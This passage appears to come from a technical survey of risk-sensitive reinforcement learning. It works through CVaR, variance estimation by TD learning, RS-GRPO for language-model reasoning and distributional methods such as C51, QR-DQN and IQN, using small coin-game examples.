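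Luo and Delage's own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. It maximises

ω · CVaR + (1 − ω) · (average of the quantiles below the cut-off)

For continuous returns, the two terms are equal, so the weight ω changes how the agent learns but not its goal. Unlike the other term, quantiles can be learned step by step from every episode, good or bad. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a quantile level at random from the tail. After each reward, it recalculates the level for the rest of the episode. A high reward lowers the level because the agent then needs less from the remaining steps to reach the same total.

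Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with only 20 episodes per update and ten runs each. At their CVaR levels of 10% and 20%, the standard method learned from two or four of those episodes. In a maze like Greenberg and colleagues', the standard method failed. Return capping earned high returns but didn't always settle on the cautious path, whereas the new method quickly settled on it. In a lunar landing task, where landing on the right added random noise to the reward, only the new method came close to always landing on the left. It also learned to balance a pendulum while avoiding a noisy region. The standard method avoided that region too, but was slower.

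These results are encouraging but cover a narrow set of problems. Luo and Delage modified the tasks so that cautious behaviour would be easy to recognise, and in the landing and pendulum tasks the added noise averages zero, so a learner can avoid it without giving up much return. They left out CeSoR because it requires control over the environment. They also haven't proved that their method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

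### Rare successes in language models

A learner can instead concentrate on its best results. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a method that Petersen and colleagues published in 2019, which learns only from episodes whose reward exceeds a chosen quantile. The CVaR gradient does the opposite, learning only from the worst episodes. Petersen's method suits problems where only the best solution matters.

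Something similar can help language models learn to solve math problems. In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. This usually raises pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. But the model can end up using so few approaches that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, stagnates or falls.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward on each problem with the entropic measure and a positive λ. If correct answers earn 1 and others 0, and the model solves a problem with probability p, the objective for that problem is

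(1/λ) · ln( 1 + p(e^λ − 1) )

The risk-adjusted value always rises with p, the probability of solving the problem, so on any single problem risk-seeking and ordinary training have the same goal. They weight problems differently, however. At λ = 2, a small improvement on a problem the model almost never solves counts about 7.4 times as much as an equal improvement on one it almost always solves. Under the average reward, the two improvements count equally.

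The RS-GRPO algorithm modifies GRPO, a standard method. The version of GRPO used for comparison weights each answer by how far its reward exceeds the average for that problem. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of 0.94 under GRPO and 2.14 under RS-GRPO at λ = 2. If 15 are correct, each correct answer gets 0.06 under GRPO and 0.03 under RS-GRPO.

The extra weight matters because a trained language model already strongly favors some approaches. Suppose a model uses a good approach (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 80% of the time and a useless one (0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.49, so the first two approaches are both better than average. But in a simple policy of this kind, the ordinary update raises an option's score in proportion to how often the policy already uses it. The mediocre approach gains so much that the good one becomes even rarer. At λ = 8,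 the good approach becomes more common instead.

Jiang and colleagues show the effect in a game with 100 options and fixed rewards. They started the policy near an option worth 0.6, although another was worth 1. With ordinary training the policy stayed at 0.6, while with λ of 4 or more it reached 1. Since the rewards were fixed, the only randomness came from the policy's choice of option. They also prove that a large enough λ always makes the best option more likely after one update, but that raising λ further eventually makes this increase smaller.

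On six sets of mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues report these average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Before training, pass@1 / pass@32 | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Training on risk-adjusted values improves on GRPO by more when the model gets 32 attempts, and with a single attempt it does about as well as GRPO or better. Methods that optimise pass@k directly can score even higher on pass@k. One of them scored 51.0 with 32 attempts on the 7B Qwen model, but its single-attempt score of 26.2 was slightly below GRPO's.

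The 7B model trained with RS-GRPO also gave more varied answers. About 8% of problems were never solved under GRPO but sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. Another 3% were always solved under GRPO but only usually solved under RS-GRPO, against 1% in the opposite direction. Two other models trained with RS-GRPO didn't beat their untrained versions when both had very many attempts. The method also needs at least one correct answer to a problem, because all the weights are zero if every answer is wrong. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

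Jiang and colleagues still track the average reward separately. As they raised λ from 0 to 8, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average reward grew more slowly. They recommend λ = 2 as a compromise. RS-GRPO computes its weights afresh from each batch of answers rather than storing a risk-adjusted value, so the plain average of the same rewards is available at any λ.

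## Can an agent learn the mean and the variance of its return side by side?

An agent that plays B many times can average the payments and the squared payments, then subtract the square of the first average from the second to get the variance of 400. In a longer task, it would have to wait for each episode to end before updating either average. TD learning lets it update its estimate of the mean before the episode ends, and a second TD learner can do the same for the variance.

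### The variance recursion

Let G be the return from state s and G′ the return from the next state. The gap between the actual return and its expected value has two parts:

G − v(s) = δ + γ [ G′ − v(S′) ]

Here δ is the TD error computed from the true values v. Squaring the right-hand side gives δ², plus γ² times the squared gap at the next state, plus a cross term, 2γδ[G′ − v(S′)]. The cross term averages zero, because once the agent has reached S′ the error δ can't change, and from there G′ equals v(S′) on average. The variance of the return therefore satisfies

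σ²(s) = E[ δ² + γ²σ²(S′) | s ]

This is a Bellman equation whose reward is the squared TD error and whose discount is the original discount squared. So the variance is a value function, and ordinary TD learning can estimate it.

In option C, the first flip produces an error of ±20, which is 400 when squared. The second flip produces an error of ±40, which is 1,600 when squared. The agent reaches the second flip half the time, so the variance is 400 + ½ × 1,600, or 1,200. Calculating the variance directly gives the same result. The average squared payment is ¼ × 6,400, or 1,600, and subtracting the squared mean of 400 leaves 1,200.

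The discount is squared because shrinking a random payment by a factor γ shrinks its variance by γ². But a discount of 0.9 can also represent a 10% chance that the task ends before the next step. If C's prize arrives one step after the first flip, the mean is 18 under both interpretations, but the variance is 972 if the prize shrinks and 1,116 if the game may end. *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) shows that the variance is always smaller when the discount shrinks the rewards. If a task can end early, the agent should treat the ending as a random outcome rather than as a discount.

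Sobel published the recursion for the variance when a task's probabilities are known in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982). Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi used it for TD learning in 2001. *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, 2018) extended the method, for example to learning about one policy while following another.

The recursion works only with the plain value. At κ = 0.5, the weighted TD rule stores 5 for the start of C and 20 for the state after a first head. The errors are then +15 and −5 on the first flip, with an average square of 125, and +60 and −20 on the second, with an average square of 2,000. The recursion returns 125 + ½ × 2,000 = 1,125, which matches neither the variance (1,200) nor the mean squared distance of the return from 5 (1,425). After a first head, the remaining return averages 40, not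 the stored 20, so the cross term no longer averages to zero. The recursion omits this term, which contributes 300.

Ordinary errors in the value estimate cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Sherstan and colleagues prove that the error in the variance is at most 3ε, where ε is at least as large as both the squared error in the value and the accumulated cross terms. For C with the values 5 and 20, this allows an error of 675, but the actual error is 75 because the missing 300 and the squared value error of 225 partly offset each other. The proof covers values in a table. Bennett (2021), in *Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods*, shows that the method also converges to a single answer with linear function approximation. That answer is the discounted sum of squared TD errors, which equals the variance only if the values are right.

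### Learning the variance or subtracting for it

The alternative is to learn the second moment M, the average squared return, and subtract the squared mean:

M(s) = E[ R² + 2γR v(S′) + γ²M(S′) | s ]

The two methods agree when their estimates are exact, but they can behave very differently during learning. Suppose the agent's estimates for B are already right, with a mean of 20 and a second moment of 800, and it uses a step size of 0.01 for the mean and 0.001 for the second moment. A head moves the mean to 20.2 and the second moment to 800.8, so the variance estimate drops from 400 to 392.8. A tail raises it to 407.2. The direct learner's variance estimate stays at 400 because the squared error is 400 either way.

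Adding 1,000 to every payment leaves the risk unchanged, but a single head then cuts the indirect estimate from 400 to about 33, and a single tail raises it to about 767. In *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, an earlier version of the same work, Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) trace these swings to extra terms in the indirect update that grow with the value. When the two step sizes are equal, the extra terms nearly cancel, and the estimate for B is 399.96 after either a head or a tail.

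The experiments fit this account. On a chain of four states with random rewards, the two methods did about equally well with equal step sizes. When the mean was learned ten times faster than the second moment, the indirect estimate first fell well below zero, which is impossible for a variance, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the right value. When the mean was learned ten times more slowly, both methods overshot, and the indirect method overshot more. On a random task with deliberate errors in the values, the indirect estimates were closer to the truth on average but fluctuated much more, so their total squared error was higher.

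The last test used a 30-state random walk from *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2016), which extended the indirect method to linear function approximation and proved that it converges. The direct method did far better there, even with a step size chosen to suit the indirect method. All the tests used small problems, and the indirect method was never much better on any of them. Sherstan and colleagues expect the gap to widen when returns are large, as in a helicopter task where a crash loses a million points.

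The indirect method has newer guarantees. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) estimates the mean and the second moment from the same transitions and bounds how many transitions are needed to estimate both the mean and the variance accurately. It also clips the variance estimate, since returns between 0 and H can't have a variance above H²/4. B, with H = 40, reaches this limit exactly.

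### Combining the two numbers

An agent with both estimates still has to choose. The usual rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

| Option | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.01 × variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 400 | 16 | −20 |
| C | 20 | 1,200 | 8 | −100 |

With a weight of 0.1, the agent would rather receive nothing than play B, although B pays 40 half the time and never results in a loss. Economists say that B dominates receiving nothing, and a score that ranks B lower is hard to defend as anyone's preference. The score for a coin flip peaks at 2.5 with a prize of 10, then falls as the prize grows, to 0 with a prize of 20 and −20 with a prize of 40.

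Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation removes the dependence on units but has the same fault. With a multiple of 1, B scores 0 and C scores −14.6. For any positive multiple, a rare enough prize gets a negative score. CVaR, the cautious expectile and the entropic measure don't have this fault, because improving an outcome never lowers their value.

The separately stored mean of 20 shows that B is profitable on average and that its score is negative only because of the penalty. The designer can then lower the weight to 0.01, which ranks B first, without relearning the mean or the variance. In a longer task, the agent may have to relearn both, because a new weight may change its later actions, and the stored mean and variance describe its old actions.

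But the fact that B can't lose can't be inferred from its mean and variance alone. A normally distributed payment with the same mean and variance loses money about 16% of the time. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the two moments more cautiously, to limit the chance of a bad outcome whatever the shape of the distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of a return at least t below the mean is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). The resulting upper bound on the chance of a payment of 0 or less is 50% for B and 75% for C, which are the true chances. The bound on the chance of B losing 1 or more is 48%, although the true chance is zero. The paper justifies accepting a loose bound on the grounds that estimates based on counting violations, or on CVaR, become unreliable when violations are rare, while the Cantelli estimate stays stable.

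### Finding the best policy is much harder

For a fixed policy, the variance is no harder to calculate than the mean. Choosing a policy is harder, because variance depends on how later rewards correlate with earlier ones. Suppose the agent plays B and is then offered a free 40, which it can refuse. If it always accepts, its total has a mean of 60 and a variance of 400, so its score is 20 with a weight of 0.1 on variance. If it accepts only after a tail, its total is always 40 and its score is 40, so this measure favors refusing the free 40 after a head.

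Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) use a similar example in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* and warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses to keep the variance small. The plan also requires the agent to remember what it has won. If the agent recalculates its score after a head, accepting scores 40 and refusing scores 0, so it accepts and abandons the plan.

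Sobel had already found that two plans can have the same variance from every state, yet differ in variance once the same random step comes before both. The variance then also depends on how much each plan's mean return varies between states. This is an obstacle for methods that improve a policy one step at a time, because they rely on comparisons between plans at later steps still holding at earlier ones.

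Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is NP-hard, as it is for static value at risk. In their construction, a coin flip either ends the task with a total of 0 or sends the agent through n states. In the i-th state, the agent chooses whether to gain or lose a fixed whole number rᵢ. The return has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but it is a classic hard problem for long lists of large numbers. Maximising expected return in the same task is trivial, since the agent takes every gain.

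An algorithm can find approximately optimal policies in reasonable time when the rewards are whole numbers of modest size and the agent tracks its running total. The problem stays hard even with small whole-number rewards if the agent can see only the current state and the time. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described fixed-length tasks as still lacking an efficient approach.

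Randomising can help when the designer limits the variance instead of penalising it. With a limit of 200, B alone has too much variance, but an agent that plays B about 48% of the time and A otherwise stays within the limit and averages 17.4. No fixed penalty on variance would make the agent choose this mixture. Mixing two options adds variance of its own, so under a penalty the mixture always scores below the better option.

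### Actors with two sources of advice

Practical methods settle for a policy that small changes can't improve. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, use policy gradient methods, prove that their algorithms converge to local optima, and test them on a portfolio problem. A method of this kind for the mean minus c times the variance can weight each episode by

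G − c ( G² − 2JG )

where J is the agent's current average return. The agent has to track J separately, because a single episode can't supply an unbiased estimate of a product of two averages. Suppose it plays A and B equally often, so J is 17.5. At c = 0.01, episodes of A get a weight of 18 and episodes of B average 19, so B becomes more likely. At c = 0.1, the weights are 45 and 10, so A does.

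In 2013 Tamar and Mannor added critics that learn the moments of the return. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) sets a limit on the variance. Jain and colleagues later replaced the second-moment critic with one that learns the variance directly. All these designs keep a separate estimate of the plain value and combine it with the variance only in the actor's update.

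Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, argue against the second critic because it adds a network and more settings to tune, and its errors can mislead the actor. Their method instead penalises the spread of the value estimates. One version keeps several copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the experience, and measures how much the copies differ. The other measures how far the estimates have moved during training.

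Panda and colleagues report reductions of up to 83% in the variance of returns on test problems, matching or beating the method of Jain and colleagues. In a simulated case study of superconductor manufacturing, the standard deviation of returns fell by 63%. However, the penalty is the variance among the copies, which differs from the variance of the return. If an agent plays B repeatedly, the variance of the return is 400, but the variance among the copies averages about 11 with a step size of 0.1 and about 1 with a step size of 0.01. The convergence proof requires the penalty to be bounded, but not accurate. It also assumes shrinking step sizes, which would make the disagreement about B fade. Panda and colleagues also subtract the penalty inside every TD target, so the agent needs one fewer critic but no longer has an estimate of value without the penalty.

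### Penalising uneven rewards instead

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, keep the mean separate but replace the variance of the return with something easier to optimise. Reward volatility is the average squared distance of each reward from the policy's average reward per step, J, with later steps discounted. For a given J, it has an ordinary linear Bellman equation:

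X(s, a) = ( R − J )² + γ E[ X(S′, A′) ]

An actor can therefore use many of the standard methods, including updates whose exact form guarantees an improvement each time. However, J changes with the policy, and an unbiased estimate of X would need three separate sets of episodes. In practice, Bisi and colleagues use one set and accept a small bias.

Volatility ignores how rewards at different times are related. Suppose an agent receives two payments, each equally likely to be 0 or 40. The variance of the total is 1,600 if one coin flip decides both payments, 800 if two separate flips decide them, and 0 if the second payment is 40 exactly when the first is 0. The volatility is 400 in all three cases.

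A low volatility still guarantees a low variance, because the variance of the return can't exceed the volatility divided by (1 − γ)². This bound can be very loose. If γ = 0.99 and every reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the bound is 199 times the true variance.

Volatility penalises swings in reward even when they involve no chance. In an example from Bisi and colleagues, two fixed cycles of rewards both have zero return variance, but one swings ten times as far as the other. An agent using the mean-variance score would pick the cycle with larger swings for even the smallest gain in return. That could be the wrong choice for a trading desk that has to report its position every day, but a saver who cares only about the final balance has no reason to give up return for smoother rewards.

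In a simulated portfolio task, optimising volatility reduced the return variance almost exactly as well as a method that targeted the variance. On daily prices of the S&P 500 share index, the new method gave a better trade-off between return and volatility than applying an exponential utility to each reward. The exponential method also became unstable at high levels of caution. Neither test involved live trading. The substitute has the same fault as mean-variance scores, because volatility and variance are equal in a one-step game. A weight of 0.1 therefore still gives B a score of −20.

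## Can one learned distribution of returns supply both value and risk?

Option B pays 0 half the time and 40 half the time, so it can't lose money. Its mean of 20 and variance of 400 aren't enough to establish this. An agent that stored the full distribution could calculate the mean, the variance or any other measure from it when needed. Distributional reinforcement learning is a family of methods that learn such distributions with TD updates.

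### A Bellman equation for distributions

Ordinary value learning averages over the random reward and the random next state. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, leave the averages out:

Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(S′, A′)

Here Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, and the two sides of the equation have the same distribution. To update its estimate, the agent takes the stored distribution for the next state and action, multiplies every return by γ and adds the reward. It then mixes the results according to how often each next state occurs. In option C, a first head leads to 0 or 80 with equal probability, and a first tail always leads to 0. Mixing the two equally gives 80 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4.

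Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the true distribution. They measure error with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles of two distributions. The distance between A and B is 20, because B's returns are 15 lower than A's in the lower half of the distribution and 25 higher in the upper half. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, at most 35% of it remains after ten updates.

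Researchers had used such equations for risk well before 2017. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010) derived one for the probability density of the return in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, so that an agent could evaluate value at risk and other criteria from a single estimate. They fitted curves of a fixed shape, such as a normal curve. In that case, the update to the mean uses the ordinary TD error, and the update to the spread uses the squared TD error plus γ² times the next state's variance. This is the variance recursion again, so the fitted curve for B would still include a 16% chance of a loss.

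### Fixed bins or movable quantiles

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, stores a probability for each of 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and doesn't assume that the distribution has a particular shape. An updated return usually falls between two of these fixed returns, so the algorithm splits its probability between them in proportion to how close it is to each.

Suppose the bins for the coin game are 10 apart. The algorithm then represents A's payment of 15 as an even chance of 10 or 20. The mean is still 15, but the variance is 25 instead of 0, and the CVaR over the worst 10% is 10 instead of 15. The designer also has to choose the range of the bins in advance. If the highest bin is 40, the algorithm counts C's prize of 80 as 40, and C's mean drops to 10.

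On 57 Atari games, C51 reached a median score of 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, the deep Q-learning agent it modified. The mean scores were 701% and 228%. The paper first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51 because the evaluation episodes in one game had run too long. C51 chose its actions by their mean return alone, so caution does not explain the improvement. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a distribution gives the network more to predict and makes training more stable.

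In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), Dabney, Rowland and colleagues reversed the design. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, stores N adjustable returns, each with a fixed probability of 1/N and each estimating a quantile. If a sampled target is above the estimate for level τ, the estimate moves up by ατ, where α is the step size. If the target is below, the estimate moves down by α(1 − τ). At the 10% level, downward steps are nine times as large as upward ones, so the estimate stops drifting when 10% of targets fall below it.

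Like quantile regression, Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule weights positive and negative errors differently, but its steps grow with the size of the error, so it finds expectiles instead of quantiles. The best-performing version of QR-DQN scales its steps this way only for small errors, so its estimates lie between quantiles and expectiles. It needs no preset range of returns, and its median Atari score was 33 percentage points higher than C51's.

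The average of the quantile estimates doesn't always equal the true mean. With N = 5, the levels are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the estimates for C are four zeros and one 80, which average 16 instead of 20. With N = 100, the estimates are 75 zeros and 25 eighties, which average 20.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed list of quantile levels. Its network, IQN, takes any level τ as an input and outputs the return at that quantile. On Atari games, IQN scored well above QR-DQN and almost matched Rainbow, which combines several other improvements to DQN. Averaging IQN's outputs over levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1 gives the mean, and drawing them only from 0 to 0.8 gives the CVaR over the worst 80% of returns. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies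 the same idea to costs, where the worst outcomes are in the upper tail.

### Reading risk from the stored returns

With 100 stored quantiles, an agent could hold the following for the coin game:

| Option | Stored returns | Mean | Chance of nothing | CVaR, worst 60% | CVaR, worst 80% | CVaR, worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 fifteens | 15 | 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 50 zeros, 50 forties | 20 | 50% | 6.7 | 15 | 17.8 |
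| C | 75 zeros, 25 eighties | 20 | 75% | 0 | 5 | 13.3 |

Each CVaR is the average of the lowest 60, 80 or 90 numbers. At 60% the agent chooses A, and at 90% it chooses B. A designer can switch between these levels, or to the entropic measure, without new learning. The forecast for B stays at 20 whichever measure the designer uses.

This works because each option ends the game, so the risk level can't affect anything that happens later. In a longer task, the stored distribution also depends on what the agent will do next.

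### The next action changes the stored mean

Suppose the agent can take 17 and leave, or enter the coin game. To learn the return distribution for entering, it has to assume which option it will choose inside. If it ranks options by CVaR over the worst 60%, it will choose A, so entering returns 15 with certainty. The mean of 15 is the correct expected return for this cautious policy, but the best achievable mean is 20.

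Now the designer makes the agent risk-neutral. Inside the game, it would switch to B immediately, because B's distribution was already correct. But the agent leaves instead of entering, because its distribution for entering still has a mean of 15 and leaving gives a return of 17. It first has to relearn the value of entering. An agent that also needs the best achievable mean could learn a second distribution, which assumes that it always takes the next action with the highest mean.

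When an IQN agent selects actions using a risk measure, the published update uses the same measure to select the next action in the TD target.

The distribution can be unstable even if the agent always picks the action with the highest mean. Inside the game, B and C both have a mean of 20. A tiny error in either estimate decides which one the update assumes, so the learned chance of getting nothing after entering can jump between 50% and 75% while the mean for entering stays at 20. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means converge to the best achievable values at the usual rate, but the distributions may never converge.

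### Neither static nor nested CVaR

Choosing every action by CVaR, including the next action in the update, became the usual way to make distributional agents risk-averse. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves that this method can fail to optimise either static or nested CVaR. Two coin games show how the paper's counterexamples work for an agent that uses CVaR over the worst 40% of returns.

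In one game, the agent flips a coin. Heads pays 40 and ends the game, while tails leads to a choice between 4 for sure and a second flip that pays 40 on heads and nothing on tails. The worst 40% of outcomes from the second flip are all tails, so the agent scores it 0 and takes the 4. Its return from the whole game is then 4 or 40 with equal probability, and the static CVaR is 4. If it always took the second flip, it would end with nothing 25% of the time, and its static CVaR would be (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 40)/0.4, or 15.

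In the other game, the agent has to choose at the start between a certain reward of 4 and two coin flips that give 40 if either lands heads. The distribution for the flips has a CVaR of 15, so the agent takes them. But an agent that optimises nested CVaR takes the 4, because it values the position after a first tail at 0, and this makes the flips worth 0 at the start too.

So the method fails to achieve the best static CVaR in one game and the best nested CVaR in the other. Unlike Gagne and Dayan's agent, which abandoned its plans when it reapplied CVaR, this agent keeps to its plans because its stored distribution already accounts for how cautiously it will act later.

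Lim and Malik's correction gives the agent a target return. At the start, it sets the target to the 40% quantile of its chosen action's distribution. After each reward r, the target becomes

(target − r)/γ

and the agent picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. If the agent expects to take the second flip in the first game, its target is 40. After a tail the target is still 40, and the expected shortfall is 20 for another flip and 36 for the sure 4, so it flips.

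But the agent can also keep choosing the cautious plan because it expects to. If it expects to take the 4, its target is 4. After a tail, the sure payment then has no shortfall, while the flip has an expected shortfall of 2. Lim and Malik prove that the best policy is stable under their update if that policy depends only on the current state and some further conditions hold. They leave open whether learning always reaches it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also objects that the target comes from a distribution the agent is still learning. It offers a method for other risk measures and proves that the method converges.

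The correction did well in Lim and Malik's tests. In one, the agent chose three times between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Among policies that depend only on the current state, always choosing the riskier reward is best at CVaR levels above about 63%, because some of the risk averages out over three steps. For the last decision alone, the riskier reward is better only above about 83%. Between those levels, the usual method therefore chooses the safer reward at the last step when the riskier one would be better overall. It did worse than the corrected method at every level tested.

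On stock options, Lim and Malik trained with prices from 2005 to 2015 and tested with prices from 2016 to 2019. The corrected method again had the better CVaR, especially at low levels. In the Atari game Asterix, the usual method did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both the mean and the CVaR over the worst 25%. That comparison covers only one game and three training runs, after only 30 million steps.

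### Adding the target to the state

Bäuerle and Ott had shown in 2011 how to optimise static CVaR properly. Like the later method of Bisi and colleagues, theirs adds the running total to the state, here in the form of the remaining target. For each starting target, the agent finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall, and a separate search picks the starting target with the highest value of

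target − (smallest expected shortfall)/τ

where τ is the CVaR level. In the game with the second choice, a target of 4 scores 4, and a target of 40 scores 40 − 10/0.4, or 15. The search compares both, so the agent isn't trapped by the cautious plan.

However, the target can take any value in a range, which makes the state space much larger. Lim and Malik note that an agent may have to experience the same transition many times with different targets. The agent also gets no reward until the end of the episode, when it learns how far it fell short of the target.

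Endless tasks have no final step at which to deliver that reward. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that Bäuerle and Ott's Bellman equation then contains no reward. It sets each value equal to γ times the average next value, so a value of zero everywhere is a solution. Bäuerle and Ott excluded that solution by restricting which functions the calculation may start from, but a designer can't easily impose the same restriction on a neural network.

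Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for progress towards the target:

max(target, 0) − max(target − r, 0)

If the target is 40 and the agent receives 15, the payment is 15. Once it has reached the target, further gains pay nothing. For a positive starting target, the discounted payments add up to the return capped at that target, the quantity that Mead and colleagues used. In the coin game, the average capped returns are:

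| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

For each target, the smallest expected shortfall is the target minus the best entry in its row. At a CVaR level of 60%, the three targets score 15, 6.7 and −20, so the agent aims for 15 and plays A. At 90%, they score 15, 17.8 and 13.3, so it aims for 40 and plays B. The agent can therefore choose an action for any risk level after learning one table.

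At a target of 80, no payment exceeds the cap, so the best entry in that row is the best achievable mean. The table therefore contains that mean as well as the risk figures, and neither alters the other. The entries for lower targets are averages of capped payments (B's 7.5 uses a cap of 15), so they aren't forecasts of return. An agent that needed a cautious policy's mean return would have to learn it separately.

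Muni and colleagues prove that their update converges from any bounded starting values. They store the target on a grid and prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the grid spacing, with a factor that depends on γ. Their grid analysis and experiments cover tasks with no positive rewards, although they say the results can be adapted. They report that their algorithms learned policies that matched the requested level of caution.

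### A decomposition that overstates CVaR

Chow and colleagues in 2015, and Stanko and Macek in 2019, tried to avoid tracking rewards by using a formula that splits the CVaR at the start into CVaRs at later states, each with its own level. The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can give the wrong answer when an agent uses it to choose a policy.

Suppose a coin flip pays 20 on heads, and on tails the agent chooses between 10 for sure and option B. The agent wants the highest CVaR over the worst 50% of outcomes. If it plans to take the 10, the worst half is the whole tails branch, which averages 10. If it plans to play B, the worst half is the 25% chance of nothing plus 25% from the heads branch, which together also average 10. Its CVaR is therefore 10 under either plan.

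The formula finds the worst half by asking which split between the two branches gives the lowest average. When an agent uses the formula to plan, it can assume a different action after tails for each possible split. If the whole tails branch counts, it assumes that it will play B, which averages 20. If only half of the branch counts, it assumes the sure 10. The lowest average now comes from counting two-thirds of the tails branch, where B's CVaR is also 10:

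(1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × 20)/0.5 = 13.3

No policy can achieve 13.3, because the agent has to decide what it will do after tails. If it were offered a sure 12 instead of this game, it would refuse and end up with a CVaR of 10. This example has no rounding or sampling error, so a finer grid or more data wouldn't help.

### Beyond a single CVaR level

CVaR ignores everything above its cut-off. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) optimises spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles in which a better outcome never gets more weight than a worse one. One such measure, half the mean plus half the CVaR over the worst 80%, gives A a score of 15, B 17.5 and C 12.5.

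Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, QR-SRM, adds the reward so far and the current discount weight to the state. It constructs a utility function from the quantiles of the return at the start, finds the best policy for that function, and reconstructs the function from the new policy's quantiles. The learned distribution lets it do this reconstruction with a simple formula, whereas earlier work needed a global search. Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best policy. For CVaR over the worst 40%, it could stay with the plan that takes the sure 4, since that plan's quantile sets the target to 4.

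Moghimi and Ku still use the decomposition that Hau and colleagues criticised, but only to explain a finished policy. They use it to find the risk level the agent is in effect applying at each later state. This level can change, as it did for Gagne and Dayan's precommitted agent, which went from 10% to 100% after bad luck. Moghimi and Ku report better results than both risk-neutral and risk-averse distributional methods in several settings.

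*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* also adds a running total to the state, and keeps a whole distribution for each combination of state and total. Muni and colleagues describe two other recent attempts. Kim and Min (2026) learn a tail value and a tail probability instead of tracking a target, but their method works only for tasks of fixed length. Bäuerle and colleagues (2026) learn distributions for static risk, but their method still gives no reward until the end.

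### Goals that need no running total

Marthe and colleagues showed that linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that don't need these additions in undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

This is because the agent picks later actions without knowing how it reached its current state. Its preference between two gambles must therefore stay the same when other outcomes could have occurred instead. CVaR doesn't meet this requirement. When the choice stands alone, a sure 4 has a higher CVaR at the 40% level than a coin flip for 40, but the flip has the higher CVaR if the agent faces the choice only after an earlier flip lands tails. The preference must also stay the same whatever the agent has already earned, which rules out square-root utility.

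The usual method therefore works for an entropic agent in such tasks. The agent can choose every action by the entropic value of its stored distribution, and the mean of that distribution is the plain value of the policy it follows. Optimizing CVaR still requires the larger state.

### What the stored distribution can miss

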